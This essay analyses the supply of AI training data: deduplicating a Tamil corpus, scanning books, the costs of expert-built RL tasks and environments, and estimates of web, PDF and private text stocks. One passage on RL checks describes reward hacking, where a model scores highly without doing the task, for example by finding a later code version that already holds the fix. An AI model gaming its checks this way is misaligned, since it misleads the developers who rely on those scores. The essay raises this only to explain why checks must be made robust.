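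The team was more surprised by how much of its text was duplicated. It had estimated that its sources held about 45 billion tokens of native Tamil, meaning text that wasn't machine-translated. Removing duplicates with MinHash, using the same 14 groups of eight hashes as FineWeb, left 18.6 billion, largely because most public Tamil corpora come from the same few web crawls. MinHash also wrongly treated 259,644 unrelated documents as copies of one another, because standard passages shared by news sites linked them in a chain. The researchers noticed only when they read the largest groups of supposed duplicates, and they tightened the rule for what counted as a copy. After further cleaning, 13.9 billion tokens remained, and training had to repeat most sources.

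Even then the corpus wasn't ready. A coding agent (an AI system that can write and run programs) read through the packed documents in four rounds and found new defects every time. Early on, it found that the cleaning had destroyed the indentation that Python programs need to work. A rule added in the third round to remove junk with very long lines mostly removed legitimate pages of mathematics, so the team narrowed it and rebuilt the affected sources.

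The comparison between six days of training and months of data work is weak evidence about large laboratories. Agaram 2.5B took less than 10²¹ FLOP to train, under two millionths of the estimate for Grok 4, and a frontier training run lasts for months. The project also spent time on work other than data, including about three weeks lost to failed attempts to train the first model on rented GPUs.

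A large laboratory would still face some of the same problems. Someone had to read the rejected passages to discover that a filter was discarding good books, and faster computers would not have changed that. The project's sources also became smaller and smaller. Five of its roughly 40 sources of native Tamil supplied 70% of the tokens, but the rest needed checking too. A laboratory can, however, employ more readers and check many sources at once.

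The project is weaker evidence that build time limits growth, because Kumaresan and colleagues name native Tamil text, not time, as their "binding constraint". They wanted about 29 billion Tamil tokens for training but had fewer than half that many unique ones, and another month of filtering the same crawls would not have made up the difference.

### Reuse and automation

Developers rarely build a corpus from scratch. Qin and colleagues took all their general web text, 4.28 trillion tokens, from a corpus that NVIDIA had already cleaned, and Liu and colleagues assembled most of their first corpus from existing datasets. If the required size grows 2.24-fold each year, last year's corpus supplies 45% of this year's. Reuse therefore saves a lot of work, but the amount of new text needed still grows 2.24-fold a year.

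Reusing existing corpora also takes work. Liu and colleagues reclassified FineWeb because the earlier classifier was trained using a Llama model, and they thought Meta's licence for that model might restrict their own release. Combining public corpora also adds less text than their sizes suggest, because they overlap. In the Tamil project, 44% of the text in the CulturaX corpus was in groups of near-duplicates that also included documents from another corpus, OSCAR.

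Models can do some of the reading. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* describes one small model that checks each line of a web page and removes advertisements and navigation bars, and another that rates whole documents on qualities such as accuracy and coherence. Models can also replace some ablation runs. The MobileLLM-R1 team used about 6,200 GPU-hours to calculate influence scores, which estimate how much particular training data helps a model, and only about 400 for ablation runs that left out one dataset at a time.

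Automatic readers make mistakes that a person would notice at once. In the Tamil project, a language model checking question-and-answer pairs gave a score of 0.97 to one whose source passage was mostly a single repeated letter. The answer had copied the only readable words. The coding agent was more useful, but it needed four rounds, and some of the defects it found in later rounds came from repairs made after earlier ones. Automation probably cuts the hours of reading per source by a large factor, but someone still has to check the results.

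### Improving the corpus during training

A developer can also start training before the corpus is finished. Liu and colleagues did this because pretraining takes so long that better data and methods appear before it ends. They trained their models on 6.3 trillion tokens from the first version of their corpus, then on 4.2 trillion from a second version with more mathematics and code. They switched at that point because the models had been trained on the main Japanese sources about once.

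To test the changes, Liu and colleagues took a copy of the smaller model saved after 3.8 trillion tokens and continued training it on each candidate mixture. Of the five changes, only adding a mathematics corpus clearly improved results on one of their two sets of tests, and none did on the other. They adopted that change along with a larger code collection, which seemed to help on coding tasks. The main run could continue during such tests because its learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the model, was constant. Many training schedules lower this rate steadily towards a date fixed in advance. Liu and colleagues lowered it only at the end of each phase, so they could decide later how long to continue training and on what data.

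This means that some of the construction time doesn't delay training. If a nine-month run used tokens at a steady rate and had the same 60:40 split, the second corpus wouldn't be needed until more than five months after the start. The first corpus would still have to be ready when the run began.

Longer training runs leave more time to improve a corpus during training, but that time may stop growing around 2027, when runs reach their maximum useful length. Epoch AI estimates this limit at about nine months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The limit exists because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods, so beyond a certain length, a run that started later and finished on the same day would produce a better model. Epoch AI puts the annual gains at about 1.35-fold for computing power per dollar and threefold for training methods, though the second figure could be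 from twofold to sixfold.

The time between a model's newest data and its release is a rough measure of the whole delay. JD.com used Common Crawl data up to October 2025 for JoyAI-LLM Flash and published its report about six months later, in April 2026. LLM-jp-4's mathematics corpus included crawls through the end of 2025, and the paper followed in October 2026. The newest dated web collections in Agaram 2.5B have 24 August 2026 in their names, two months before the chat model was ready. FineWeb is a corpus, so it involved no large training run. It included a crawl from early 2024, and its paper followed that June.

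These gaps include training and, for the models, the work of turning them into assistants, so the newest text must have gone through the pipeline in less time than the full gap. They don't show how long the developers spent designing the pipeline or preparing older text. If data needs grow 2.24-fold a year, a six-month delay leaves a corpus too small by a factor of 1.5, and a ten-month delay, the length of LLM-jp-4's gap, leaves it too small by a factor of about 2. Neither factor would grow from one generation to the next unless the delay got longer.

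## The time and labour needed to scan, write or check data

Web text needs a lot of cleaning, but it is already written and in digital form. Other training data takes more human work. Someone has to scan a printed book before a model can learn from it. If nobody has recorded how a lawyer searches a client's files for a hidden liability, a developer has to pay a lawyer to demonstrate it.

### Turning books into training text

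Developers can buy printed books or borrow them, as Google did. Starting in the mid-2000s, Google scanned library books on special machines and then returned them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Secret tracking device placed in rare book ends up in Amazon*. Harvard Library's part of the project began in 2006. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) reports that it produced about a million volumes and 394 million pages, or roughly 250 billion tokens. That is less than 1% of the 32 trillion tokens in DeepSeek's corpus.

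A scanner produces images of pages, which a text-recognition program must then turn into text. Google had already done this for the Harvard books, but retrieving the files still took at least 15 days because Google's system first had to convert most volumes into a form the library could download. Recognised text also contains misread characters and clutter such as page headers. *Institutional Books* (2026) describes a later project that cleaned and deduplicated the text of the 983,000 out-of-copyright volumes. This left 217 billion tokens, about a tenth fewer than in the first release 14 months earlier.

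A company that buys books can scan them faster than one that borrows them, because it can cut them up. KTNV's *Book destruction draws ire* notes that scanning a book without destroying it takes longer and costs more. Anthropic cut up its books. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), issued in a copyright case, the company hired a former manager of Google's scanning project in February 2024 to obtain "all the books in the world". The manager's team bought millions of printed books, many of them used, from distributors and retailers. Contractors removed the bindings, cut the pages to size, scanned them and threw away the paper. Engineers then chose which books to train on and removed headers, footers and page numbers. Each of the two training mixes described in the order used only a fraction of the scanned books.

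Anthropic wanted a contractor to convert between 500,000 and 2 million books in six months, according to Saueurs (2026), in *Project Panama*. The company did process millions of books within about a year, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Price (2026), in *Inside an AI Start-Up’s Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions*. At the planned maximum of 2 million books in six months, scanning a collection the size of Harvard's would take about three months. If each book had as many tokens as the average Harvard volume, about 230,000, six months of scanning at that rate would yield 0.46 trillion tokens, or 1.4% of DeepSeek's corpus. Modern books are probably shorter, which would lower the yield.

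A developer could scan books faster by hiring more scanning firms, but it might then struggle to find enough books. 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* reported in 2026 that Amazon has a warehouse in Las Vegas where employees say they do nothing but cut up and scan books. Some of them had worried about declining shipments, according to NDTV Profit's *Hidden Tracker 'Reveals' Amazon Mass-Scans, Shred Books Just To Feed AI*. This is weak evidence of a shortage, because Amazon may just have been buying fewer books. But one bookseller said that the large orders never include rare books without an ISBN, the identifying number that publishers adopted around 1970. Buyers who order this way miss many of the older books that Google scanned in libraries.

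### What it would cost to write a corpus

According to the Washington Post report, Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books, which suggests roughly $10 a book, or about $40 per million tokens. The court pointed out that Anthropic could have trained its models without any books, but would have had to spend more on, for example, staff writers to produce good prose.

A simple calculation shows how much more. Suppose 100,000 experts each write 1,000 tokens an hour, or about 800 words, for 2,000 hours a year. Together they produce

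100,000 × 1,000 × 2,000 = 2 × 10¹¹ tokens

or 0.2 trillion tokens a year. This is about 0.6% of a 32-trillion-token corpus. At $50 an hour it would cost $10 billion, or $50,000 per million tokens, which is very roughly a thousand times the price of scanned books.

These assumptions are generous, because few people can write 800 careful words an hour all year and many experts charge more than $50 an hour. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for lawyers in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At $150 an hour, the same 0.2 trillion tokens would cost $30 billion. Expert writing can't replace web text by volume at any plausible price, so developers buy it to teach models particular skills.

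### How experts make demonstrations and RL environments

The simplest kind of data to buy is a demonstration, in which an expert answers a request or records each step of a task for the model to imitate. Forethought notes that OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for this purpose. Demonstrations are useful when experts can easily produce a good example but nobody can write a reliable automatic check.

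An RL environment takes more work, because the model makes its own attempts and something has to score them. In *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Foody, who runs the data vendor Mercor, describes a legal environment the company made. Lawyers from large firms drew on real projects they had worked on to outline all the messages and files such a project would contain, and AI models filled in much of the detail. Mercor put the documents into copies of common office programs. The lawyers then wrote tasks, such as working out a shipping company's maximum liability from the documents.

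Tasks need to be the right difficulty because a model learns by comparing its better and worse attempts, and it learns nothing if they all fail or all succeed. Foody looks for tasks that a model solves once or twice in 16 attempts. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees accept one success in 64 or 128. If a model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, so a second expert has to solve it without seeing the answer.

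Barber and Denain report that a setting costs about $20,000 if it copies a simple website and around $300,000 if it is a good copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack. Cheap copies are often useless, and one researcher complained that people sell buggy websites written by AI. Careful work is slow even for specialists. Foody (2026) writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that a team Mercor acquired had spent two years recreating hundreds of business programs.

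The check is usually the hardest part. For a programming task it may be a set of tests, but a legal memo or slide deck needs a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain. The rubric has to accept several good approaches and catch dozens of possible mistakes. Either kind of check also has to resist reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. In a programming task, for example, the model might find a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Closing such loopholes takes many rounds of testing. Mercor has a model attempt each task ten times, scores the attempts with the rubric, and then has software and human reviewers check the scores.

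### Prices, hours and the size of the industry

Barber and Denain's interviewees said that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and that a few cost $20,000. A buyer who wants exclusive use of a task or environment pays four or five times as much. Foody gives a range of $50 to $10,000. In one of Foody's examples, an expert spends ten hours on a task at $150 an hour, so the task costs $1,500 before the vendor's margin.

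Chinese prices are similar. A record of a complex job done with several programs can sell for about 10,000 yuan, or roughly $1,500, according to 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an account of China's data market.

Foody also reports that Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to about 5,000 people working full time. Mercor says it has more than five million experts in its network, so each worked about half an hour on average that quarter. At 1,000 tokens an hour, they would have written 2.5 billion tokens, less than 0.01% of DeepSeek's corpus.

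These hours also limit the number of tasks. If each task takes ten hours, 2.5 million hours would be enough for about 83,000 tasks a month. Foody has said that some leading laboratories might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. Two customers of that size would need more hours than Mercor has, so either the typical task takes less than ten hours or few customers buy that many.

In *A Stargate for Data*, Will Depue, who has worked at OpenAI, estimates that developers spend roughly $7 billion a year on outside data vendors and expects this to pass $100 billion by 2030. Depue gives no breakdown of the $7 billion, and also argues that data companies are a good investment.

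Figures for individual companies make the $7 billion plausible. Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and 91% of it came from developers of foundation models, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Its June revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year. Handshake's business supplying experts was near $1 billion a year in the spring, according to ZDNet Korea's *[AI는 지금] AI가 일자리 뺏는다더니…의사·변호사 몸값 더 뛰었다, 왜?*, and Surge AI reportedly took in about $1.2 billion in 2024. The three total about $4.2 billion, excluding Scale AI and many smaller vendors. This sum mixes different years, and two of the figures extrapolate a recent period to a full year.

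Estimates of China's spending on AI training data depend heavily on what people count. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data firms. Yet 虎嗅网 puts China's whole budget for advanced training data at between 1 and 2 billion yuan, or at most about $300 million, so the two estimates can't be measuring the same thing.

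Depue's forecast for 2030 requires spending to nearly double every year. If spending grew at the 70% that Mercor reported for the first half of 2026, it would reach about $58 billion. But even $100 billion would buy relatively little text. Mercor pays its contractors 60–70% of what it bills, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. If vendors paid contractors two-thirds of $100 billion at $150 an hour, they would get about 440 million hours of work. At 1,000 tokens an hour, that is 0.44 trillion tokens, about as much as Anthropic's scanning plan might have produced in six months.

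### How much expert data improves a model

Mercor's own results suggest that a small number of expert tasks can improve a model a lot. Foody reports that training GLM 4.7, an open Chinese model, on 1,800 of the company's tasks raised its corporate law score from 4.7% to 26.6%. The compute cost about $500,000. At Foody's example price of $2,000 each, the tasks would have cost $3.6 million, about seven times as much. The model also improved on GDPval, OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations. SemiAnalysis reports that the experts who helped make GDPval averaged 14 years' experience.

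If each task took ten hours, the experts would have written about 18 million tokens, less than a millionth of DeepSeek's corpus. Reinforcement learning gets so much from so little text because the model practises each task many times. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* calls this trading compute for expertise. If the model attempts a task 64 times and writes 500,000 tokens each time, it produces 32 million tokens, and checking the attempts provides a signal about what works.

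This evidence comes from a vendor assessing its own product, and the largest gain was on the same kind of task the model had practised. Foody doesn't compare the result with training on cheap, computer-generated tasks, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from the experts. The model could learn from the tasks only because it could already solve some of them occasionally, and that ability came largely from pretraining on ordinary text. A developer with excellent tasks but a poor pretraining corpus would probably gain much less.

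Expensive tasks may still be worth buying because compute is expensive too. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assume 64 attempts at a task, each using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million. That is $480 of compute per training run, or $2,400 if a developer uses the task in five runs. They argue that it makes little sense to economise on a task that will use so much compute, and in August 2025 they predicted prices of a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Foody's $2,000 example is close to that, though tasks at $50 still sell. All three work at Mechanize, which builds such tasks. Their $15 figure is what customers paid to use a model, which may be well above the cost of running it.

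### Letting models do the work

If models could write and check the tasks, developers could make far more without hiring more experts. Forethought argues in its essay that models will increasingly do this. AI can spend a long time preparing a demonstration, write tests and rubrics, and design environments, and setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. Forethought expects this to take a lot of compute once models are better than the best human experts, because there will be no better human work to copy.

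Some of the work of checking data is already automated. *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (Brown, 2026) covers several methods, including using models as judges, building rubrics from search results and deriving checks from real changes that programmers made to their code. In computer security, one AI agent can attack a system while another defends it, so people don't always have to write the check. Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, though the salary figure excludes its contractors, who do most of the expert work.

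Foody nevertheless thinks that people will have to keep writing most tasks and rubrics. A model can't reliably list its own mistakes, and if half of its criteria are wrong, the scores are too noisy to train on. Mercor makes its money from human experts, so Foody has a reason to say this, but the argument is reasonable. It applies mainly to the best models, because a weaker model can learn from tasks that a stronger one has written. Developers that are behind can therefore replace more human work than the leaders can.

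Human reviewers don't solve the problem if they secretly use AI. A researcher at a newer AI laboratory told Barber and Denain that it was hard to make sure contractors weren't doing this. OpenAI forbids contractors who review ChatGPT's work from using AI, but one of them has said that many were caught using it. OpenAI tells the people who check the contractors' work not to use AI detectors, because the detectors are unreliable. A developer that pays for an expert's judgement may therefore get a model's instead, possibly from the same model it is trying to improve.

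Pressure on pay and time probably makes this worse. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. In China, subcontracting can have a similar effect. According to 虎嗅网, workers may earn only 1.5 to 3 yuan per item once a 5-million-yuan order reaches them, and some suppliers do the first 5% carefully and pad the rest with poor material. Buyers have started to test each supplier's data with ablation runs, and they permanently drop suppliers whose data doesn't help. These tests catch some bad data, but they take time and compute, and the developer has already paid for the data.

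Barber and Denain's interviewees found experts fairly easy to hire but had more trouble managing them and keeping quality up as the number of tasks grew. One founder said this was what limited the company's revenue. AI can help more easily with drafting than with management and quality control. Suppose a task takes six hours to draft and four to check. If AI made drafting instant, the same experts could produce 2.5 times as many tasks, but any further gain would have to come from faster checking.

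The tasks are also getting longer. Most agents now train on tasks that would take a person under ten hours, but Foody expects developers to want tasks that would take 100 or even 1,000. An expert checking that a task is possible by solving it would need two and a half weeks of full-time work for a 100-hour task and about six months for a 1,000-hour one.

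## How much text exists and how much can be found

Paid writing and scanned books add little to a corpus of tens of trillions of tokens, so developers rely mainly on text that people have already put online. Nobody has counted this text, but Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the pages search engines index contain about 510 trillion tokens, 14 times as many as Alibaba used to train Qwen3. The estimate depends on some very uncertain inputs, and a developer can collect only part of the total.

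### Estimating the stock

Villalobos and colleagues multiplied the number of indexed pages by the average amount of plain text on a page, and divided by the number of bytes in a token:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The page count is an indirect estimate of the size of Google's index. The researchers chose 100 words, some common and some rare, measured how often each appears in RefinedWeb, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should contain about 250 billion pages. Estimates from the 100 words varied widely, with a median of 250 billion and a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The figure of 7,000 bytes per page comes from Common Crawl, where the average page had about 6,100 bytes of text in 2013 and 8,200 in 2021.

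The published median is 510 trillion tokens instead of 440 trillion because the ranges around the inputs leave more room for a higher total than a lower one. The true number of pages could be 2.5 times lower than the central figure or almost five times higher. A token could take between two and five bytes, which could double the number of tokens or reduce it by a fifth. The researchers drew random values from such ranges many times, calculated the stock for each draw, and took the median of the results.

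They made two other estimates, one for Common Crawl alone and one for the whole web, including pages that search engines don't index.

| Stock | Median (trillion tokens) | 95% interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 | 75 billion unique addresses |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 | Size of Google's index |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 | Number of internet users |

The Common Crawl figure is calculated the same way, but with 75 billion pages instead of 250 billion. The archive holds more than 250 billion page captures, but most are repeat captures of the same pages.

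The researchers estimated the amount of text on the whole web from how much its users write. Using statistics from large platforms, they estimated that internet users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They assumed that the average user writes the same amount every year, so they scaled the 2024 figure by the number of users in each earlier year and added up the yearly totals.

The whole-web estimate is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. Relative to the size of the estimate, only Common Crawl's interval is narrower. The upper end of the whole-web interval is 2.7 times its lower end, almost exactly the ratio of 500 trillion to 180 trillion. The interval therefore reflects uncertainty about how much people wrote in 2024, and hardly any about whether they wrote as much in 2005 as they do now.

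The page count is the weakest input to the estimate for the indexed web. Google's web interface shows about half as many results as the data service the researchers used, and the lower numbers would halve the estimate. The estimate could also be too low if the sample overrepresents English. About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, but one observatory puts the English share of the web at 20%. If the 20% figure is right, the index could be up to 2.25 times as large as a mostly English sample suggests.

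How fast the stock of text grows is also uncertain. Google's index showed no clear growth over a decade, perhaps because old pages disappear about as fast as new ones appear, or because Google keeps the index at a fixed size. Villalobos and colleagues settled on a range of 0% to 10% a year. Even 10% is far below the 2.24-fold annual increase in dataset size that fivefold annual growth in compute requires.

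Images would add the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens, and video about 1,350 trillion. These figures count each image, or second of video, as 30 tokens of text. That is a compromise between estimates of three and several hundred, so the totals could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### How a crawler finds pages

A crawler keeps a list of known addresses and adds the links it finds on each page it fetches. It can discover a page only if a page it has already fetched links to it, or if the website includes it in a sitemap, a file listing the site's own addresses. The list soon becomes much longer than the crawler can fetch. Common Crawl therefore ranks websites by harmonic centrality, according to *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026). A site scores highly if short chains of links lead to it from many other sites. According to a mailing-list discussion,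 *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, the crawler follows some of the links in sitemaps, but only for important domains.

Crawlers that find pages by following links miss any page that nobody links to, however good it is. They also miss pages that appear only after a reader logs in or fills in a search form, such as most records in a court database. Other pages arrive almost empty and load their text through scripts, which a simple crawler doesn't run.

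The question of what percentage of the web a crawler covers has no good answer. When Allison (2025) asked it on Common Crawl's mailing list, in *CC as % of the web?*, Henry Thompson of the University of Edinburgh replied "0%, to quite a few decimal places", because websites now generate most pages on request and can produce any number of them. Rich Skrenta of Common Crawl added that aggressive crawling often leads into endless pools of unhelpful pages. A shopping site, for example, can create a separate address for every combination of colour, size and price. The pages a crawler misses could therefore make up an enormous share of the web but contain little worth reading.

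Pages also disappear. Estimates of the share of links that break each year range from 2% to 16%. Some of the content moves to a new address, but some is lost for good. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) points out that no later filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched.

### How much each crawl adds

Paris and colleagues treat the web as an urn from which each crawl draws a sample. Between crawls, a fraction α of the pages survives and new pages replace the rest. Each crawl fetches a fraction c of the pages in the urn. After many crawls, the share of fetched pages that the crawler has never seen before settles at

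(1 − α) / (1 − α(1 − c))

If 90% of pages survive from one crawl to the next and each crawl fetches 30% of them, about 27% of the pages in every crawl will be new to the crawler. If no page ever disappeared or appeared, that share would eventually fall to zero. In this model, a crawler soon works through its backlog of unfetched pages, and after that it finds new ones mainly because the web keeps changing.

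The simple version didn't fit Common Crawl well. Two ways of estimating α and c from its records between 2020 and 2025 gave different answers. A better fit came from dividing the web into a permanent core, which every crawl fetches, and a short-lived shell. After the first crawl, every discovery comes from the shell.

Common Crawl fetched 2.14 billion pages in its August 2026 crawl, 0.7 billion of them at addresses it had never visited, according to *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* by Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026). Over the preceding year, the number of pages at new addresses ranged from 479 million in June 2026, reported in Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), to 801 million in September 2025, reported by Vaughan (2025). Ten of the twelve announcements from September 2025 to August 2026 give this number, and the average is 670 million, or 30% of the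 pages fetched.

At 1,750 tokens a page, 670 million new pages hold about 1.2 trillion tokens, so a year of monthly crawls would add around 14 trillion, including spam and duplicates. The new pages would increase Common Crawl's stock of unique addresses by roughly a tenth each year. The token figure is approximate because a new address may hold old text and a revisited page may hold new text.

The crawls are also reaching fewer websites. The September 2025 crawl captured pages from 47 million hosts, and the August 2026 crawl from 40.2 million. The announcements don't explain the drop. More sites may be blocking the crawler, or Common Crawl may have changed how it selects them.

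A crawler could also fetch more good pages from the addresses it already knows. Across 5.7 million hosts, Ostendorff found almost no correlation (−0.08) between how thoroughly Common Crawl had fetched a host and the share of that host's pages that passed a quality filter. Assuming that a host's unfetched pages are as good as its fetched ones, Ostendorff estimated that a single crawl in early 2024 had missed 58 million good pages. Many were in scholarly repositories or on the sites of national and regional newspapers.

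Ostendorff's remedy is to fetch three pages from each host, score them, and then crawl the best hosts thoroughly. In simulations with small budgets, this collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same depth. The simulations used pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, so they don't show how well a live crawler would do.

The gain would be useful but modest. At 1,000 tokens a page, 58 million pages hold 58 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of DeepSeek's corpus. Ostendorff multiplies this by more than 100 crawls to get about 6 trillion tokens, but many pages are probably missing from multiple crawls and so counted more than once. The calculation also covers only addresses the crawler knows about.

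### PDFs and paper

Much of the web's most careful writing is in PDFs, such as scientific papers, government reports and technical manuals. Until March 2025, Common Crawl kept only the first mebibyte (about a million bytes) of any file. The limit hardly affected web pages but cut many PDFs short.

Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, measured the loss using 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl, all of which another project had downloaded again in full. The crawl's download limit had cut off 23% of the documents, but these held 63% of the text, because 3% of the documents contained half of all the tokens. Counting truncated files therefore greatly understates how much text is missing.

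The remaining fragments are mostly useless. A PDF normally keeps the index to its parts at the end of the file, so a program that opens a fragment often can't find the pages. One common program recovered 11.4% of the text in the truncated documents, and another recovered 1.4%. Overall, 55% to 62% of the text in the collection couldn't be recovered from the crawl with these programs. Common Crawl has since raised its limit to 5 MiB, which would still have cut off documents holding 30% of the text.

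Developers can recover truncated documents by downloading them again from the original websites. The team behind FinePDFs, a public corpus, recovered 53.5% of its truncated files this way. FinePDFs contains about 3 trillion tokens from 475 million documents in 1,733 languages, according to *EngGPT2* (2026), a paper on an Italian language model. A classifier sends documents with embedded text to a fast extraction program and scanned ones to a slower text-recognition model, which was needed for 369 million of the 1.29 billion files.

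PDFs already supply a noticeable share of pretraining data. Foppiano cites an open data collection with about 4.3 trillion tokens of text from PDFs, though its two main sources may overlap. In Ettinger and colleagues' data pool for Olmo 3, academic PDFs supplied 972 billion tokens, compared with 8.14 trillion from web pages, and the average PDF had 11 times as many tokens as the average web page. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* reports that JD.com processed tens of millions of PDFs because specialised material in medicine, law and the sciences was scarce on ordinary web pages. A few trillion tokens is more than a tenth of DeepSeek's corpus but under 1% of the estimated indexed web, so recovering text from PDFs is worthwhile even though it won't sustain growth for long.

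Some text isn't online. The US National Archives holds 13.5 billion pieces of paper and had digitised 240 million of them by December 2024, according to *Thomas Storrs on elastic data supply (from my email)* (2024). If each remaining sheet held as much text as a page in Harvard's scanned books, about 630 tokens, together they would hold about 8 trillion tokens. Many sheets are probably forms or short letters, and some are classified, so the usable amount is likely to be much smaller. The archive aimed to have 500 million sheets digitised by the end of 2026, which means digitising about 130 million a year. At that rate, the rest would take about a century.

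### Scarce languages and specialised fields

A global total is also a poor guide to whether a particular language has enough text. The Tamil project that Kumaresan and colleagues describe combined 68 datasets and still had to repeat most of its sources. Crawling can make such shortages worse because sites in small languages tend to have fewer links from the rest of the web. In Ostendorff's simulations, a crawler that visited the most central hosts first reached only about half as many top-level domains, such as .uk or .in, as one that chose hosts at random. Common Crawl asks native speakers to suggest and check links for its starting list, which should help it find sites it would miss by only following links.

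Chinese has over a billion speakers but makes up only 1.3% of web content, compared with nearly half for English, 6% for Spanish and 5% for Japanese. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports these shares, which come from the survey company W3Techs. If 1.3% of the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens were Chinese, that would be about 6.6 trillion tokens before any filtering.

The true share could be several times higher. W3Techs counts a large website the same as a small one. Wikipedia's article on *Common Crawl* lists Chinese as one of the archive's most common languages after English, but puts it at less than 6% of documents. Villalobos and colleagues also suspect that both Google and Common Crawl cover the non-Western web poorly.

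Much Chinese writing is on platforms that crawlers can't access. The owners of WeChat, which combines messaging with articles and payments, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, don't share the platforms' data with outside developers. They can train their own models on text that smaller Chinese laboratories can't get.

In June 2026, China's National Data Administration published a draft plan to increase the supply of training data. By 2028, it wants validated datasets for science, manufacturing, agriculture, energy, transport, finance, healthcare, education and online shopping, according to *The world faces an AI data crunch* (Jiang, 2026). It also wants data for newer fields such as robotics and self-driving cars, including images, audio and video. These datasets could improve coverage of skills that rarely appear on the open web. They would do less for a shortage of ordinary Chinese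 prose, because no official plan can quickly produce the kind of text that built up over decades in forums and on personal websites.

A shortage of Chinese text doesn't prevent Chinese developers from building large corpora. DeepSeek's corpus is about five times as large as the whole Chinese web would be if Chinese made up the share of the web that W3Techs reports. Developers can use English text to teach a model programming or mathematics, but English sources contain much less about Chinese regional law or everyday Chinese conversation.

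Specialised fields may lack data in every language because nobody has done the experiments that would produce it, and a better crawler can't fix that. AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, learned from the Protein Data Bank, which holds the results of more than 200,000 experiments. Thousands of researchers took 50 years to produce them, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

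### How much private data there is

Private messages, company files and medical records are another large stock of text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the text on closed platforms by calculating how much users write on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Reddit, then dividing each total by that platform's share of web traffic. The four estimates of the same quantity ranged from 140 trillion tokens (using Reddit) to 3,000 trillion (using Facebook), with a geometric mean of 760 trillion. Because the highest is about twenty times the lowest, the mean is little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

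The paper estimates that instant messages contain over 1,000 trillion tokens. Meta's apps alone carried about 100 billion messages a day in 2020, and messages in one sample averaged 5.66 words. The paper converts this to 4.5 tokens per message, but it multiplies the word count by 0.8 when it should divide. The correct figure is about seven tokens, which raises the annual total for Meta's apps from 165 trillion to about 260 trillion. Emails might add 625 trillion tokens a year if a tenth of them are unique and each has about 50 words.

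Together, these stocks could be several times the size of the indexed web. But Villalobos and colleagues doubt that developers will use private messages at scale, because there are legal obstacles and competing companies control the messages. Messages are also short and often make little sense to someone who doesn't know the people involved.

A much larger number comes from Trask and Strahm, in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, a 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They argue that AI has a problem of access and not of scarcity, because the world has digitised 180 to 200 zettabytes of data. A zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes. The largest training dataset they found, for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, had 30 trillion tokens, or about 180 terabytes at six bytes per token. The ratio is

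(1.8 × 10²³ bytes) ÷ (1.8 × 10¹⁴ bytes) = 10⁹

By the paper's own figures, the world has a billion times as much data as the largest training dataset, not the million times claimed in its title.

Neither ratio measures how much text is available. At four bytes per token, 180 zettabytes of text would be 4.5 × 10²² tokens, or more than 5 trillion for every person alive. Someone speaking 100 words a minute, day and night, would need about 85,000 years to produce that much. Nearly all of the bytes must be something other than text, such as video, photographs, sensor readings and software.

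Global totals like this one also tend to count the same data repeatedly. Villalobos and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 33 zettabytes, which covered all data that people and machines "created, captured, or replicated" in one year. Trask and Strahm's figure probably follows the same definition, so it would include copies and much data that nobody kept. For example, a film streamed to a million homes could be counted a million times, although the extra copies would teach a model nothing new.

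A language model may learn very little even from unique data. A factory sensor that records a temperature every second produces 31 million readings a year, most of them almost the same as the one before. Genomics and astronomy produce data equivalent to perhaps 10¹⁸ tokens at face value, but Villalobos and colleagues note that it is extremely repetitive and noisy. Nobody knows how much training on it would improve a model's language ability.

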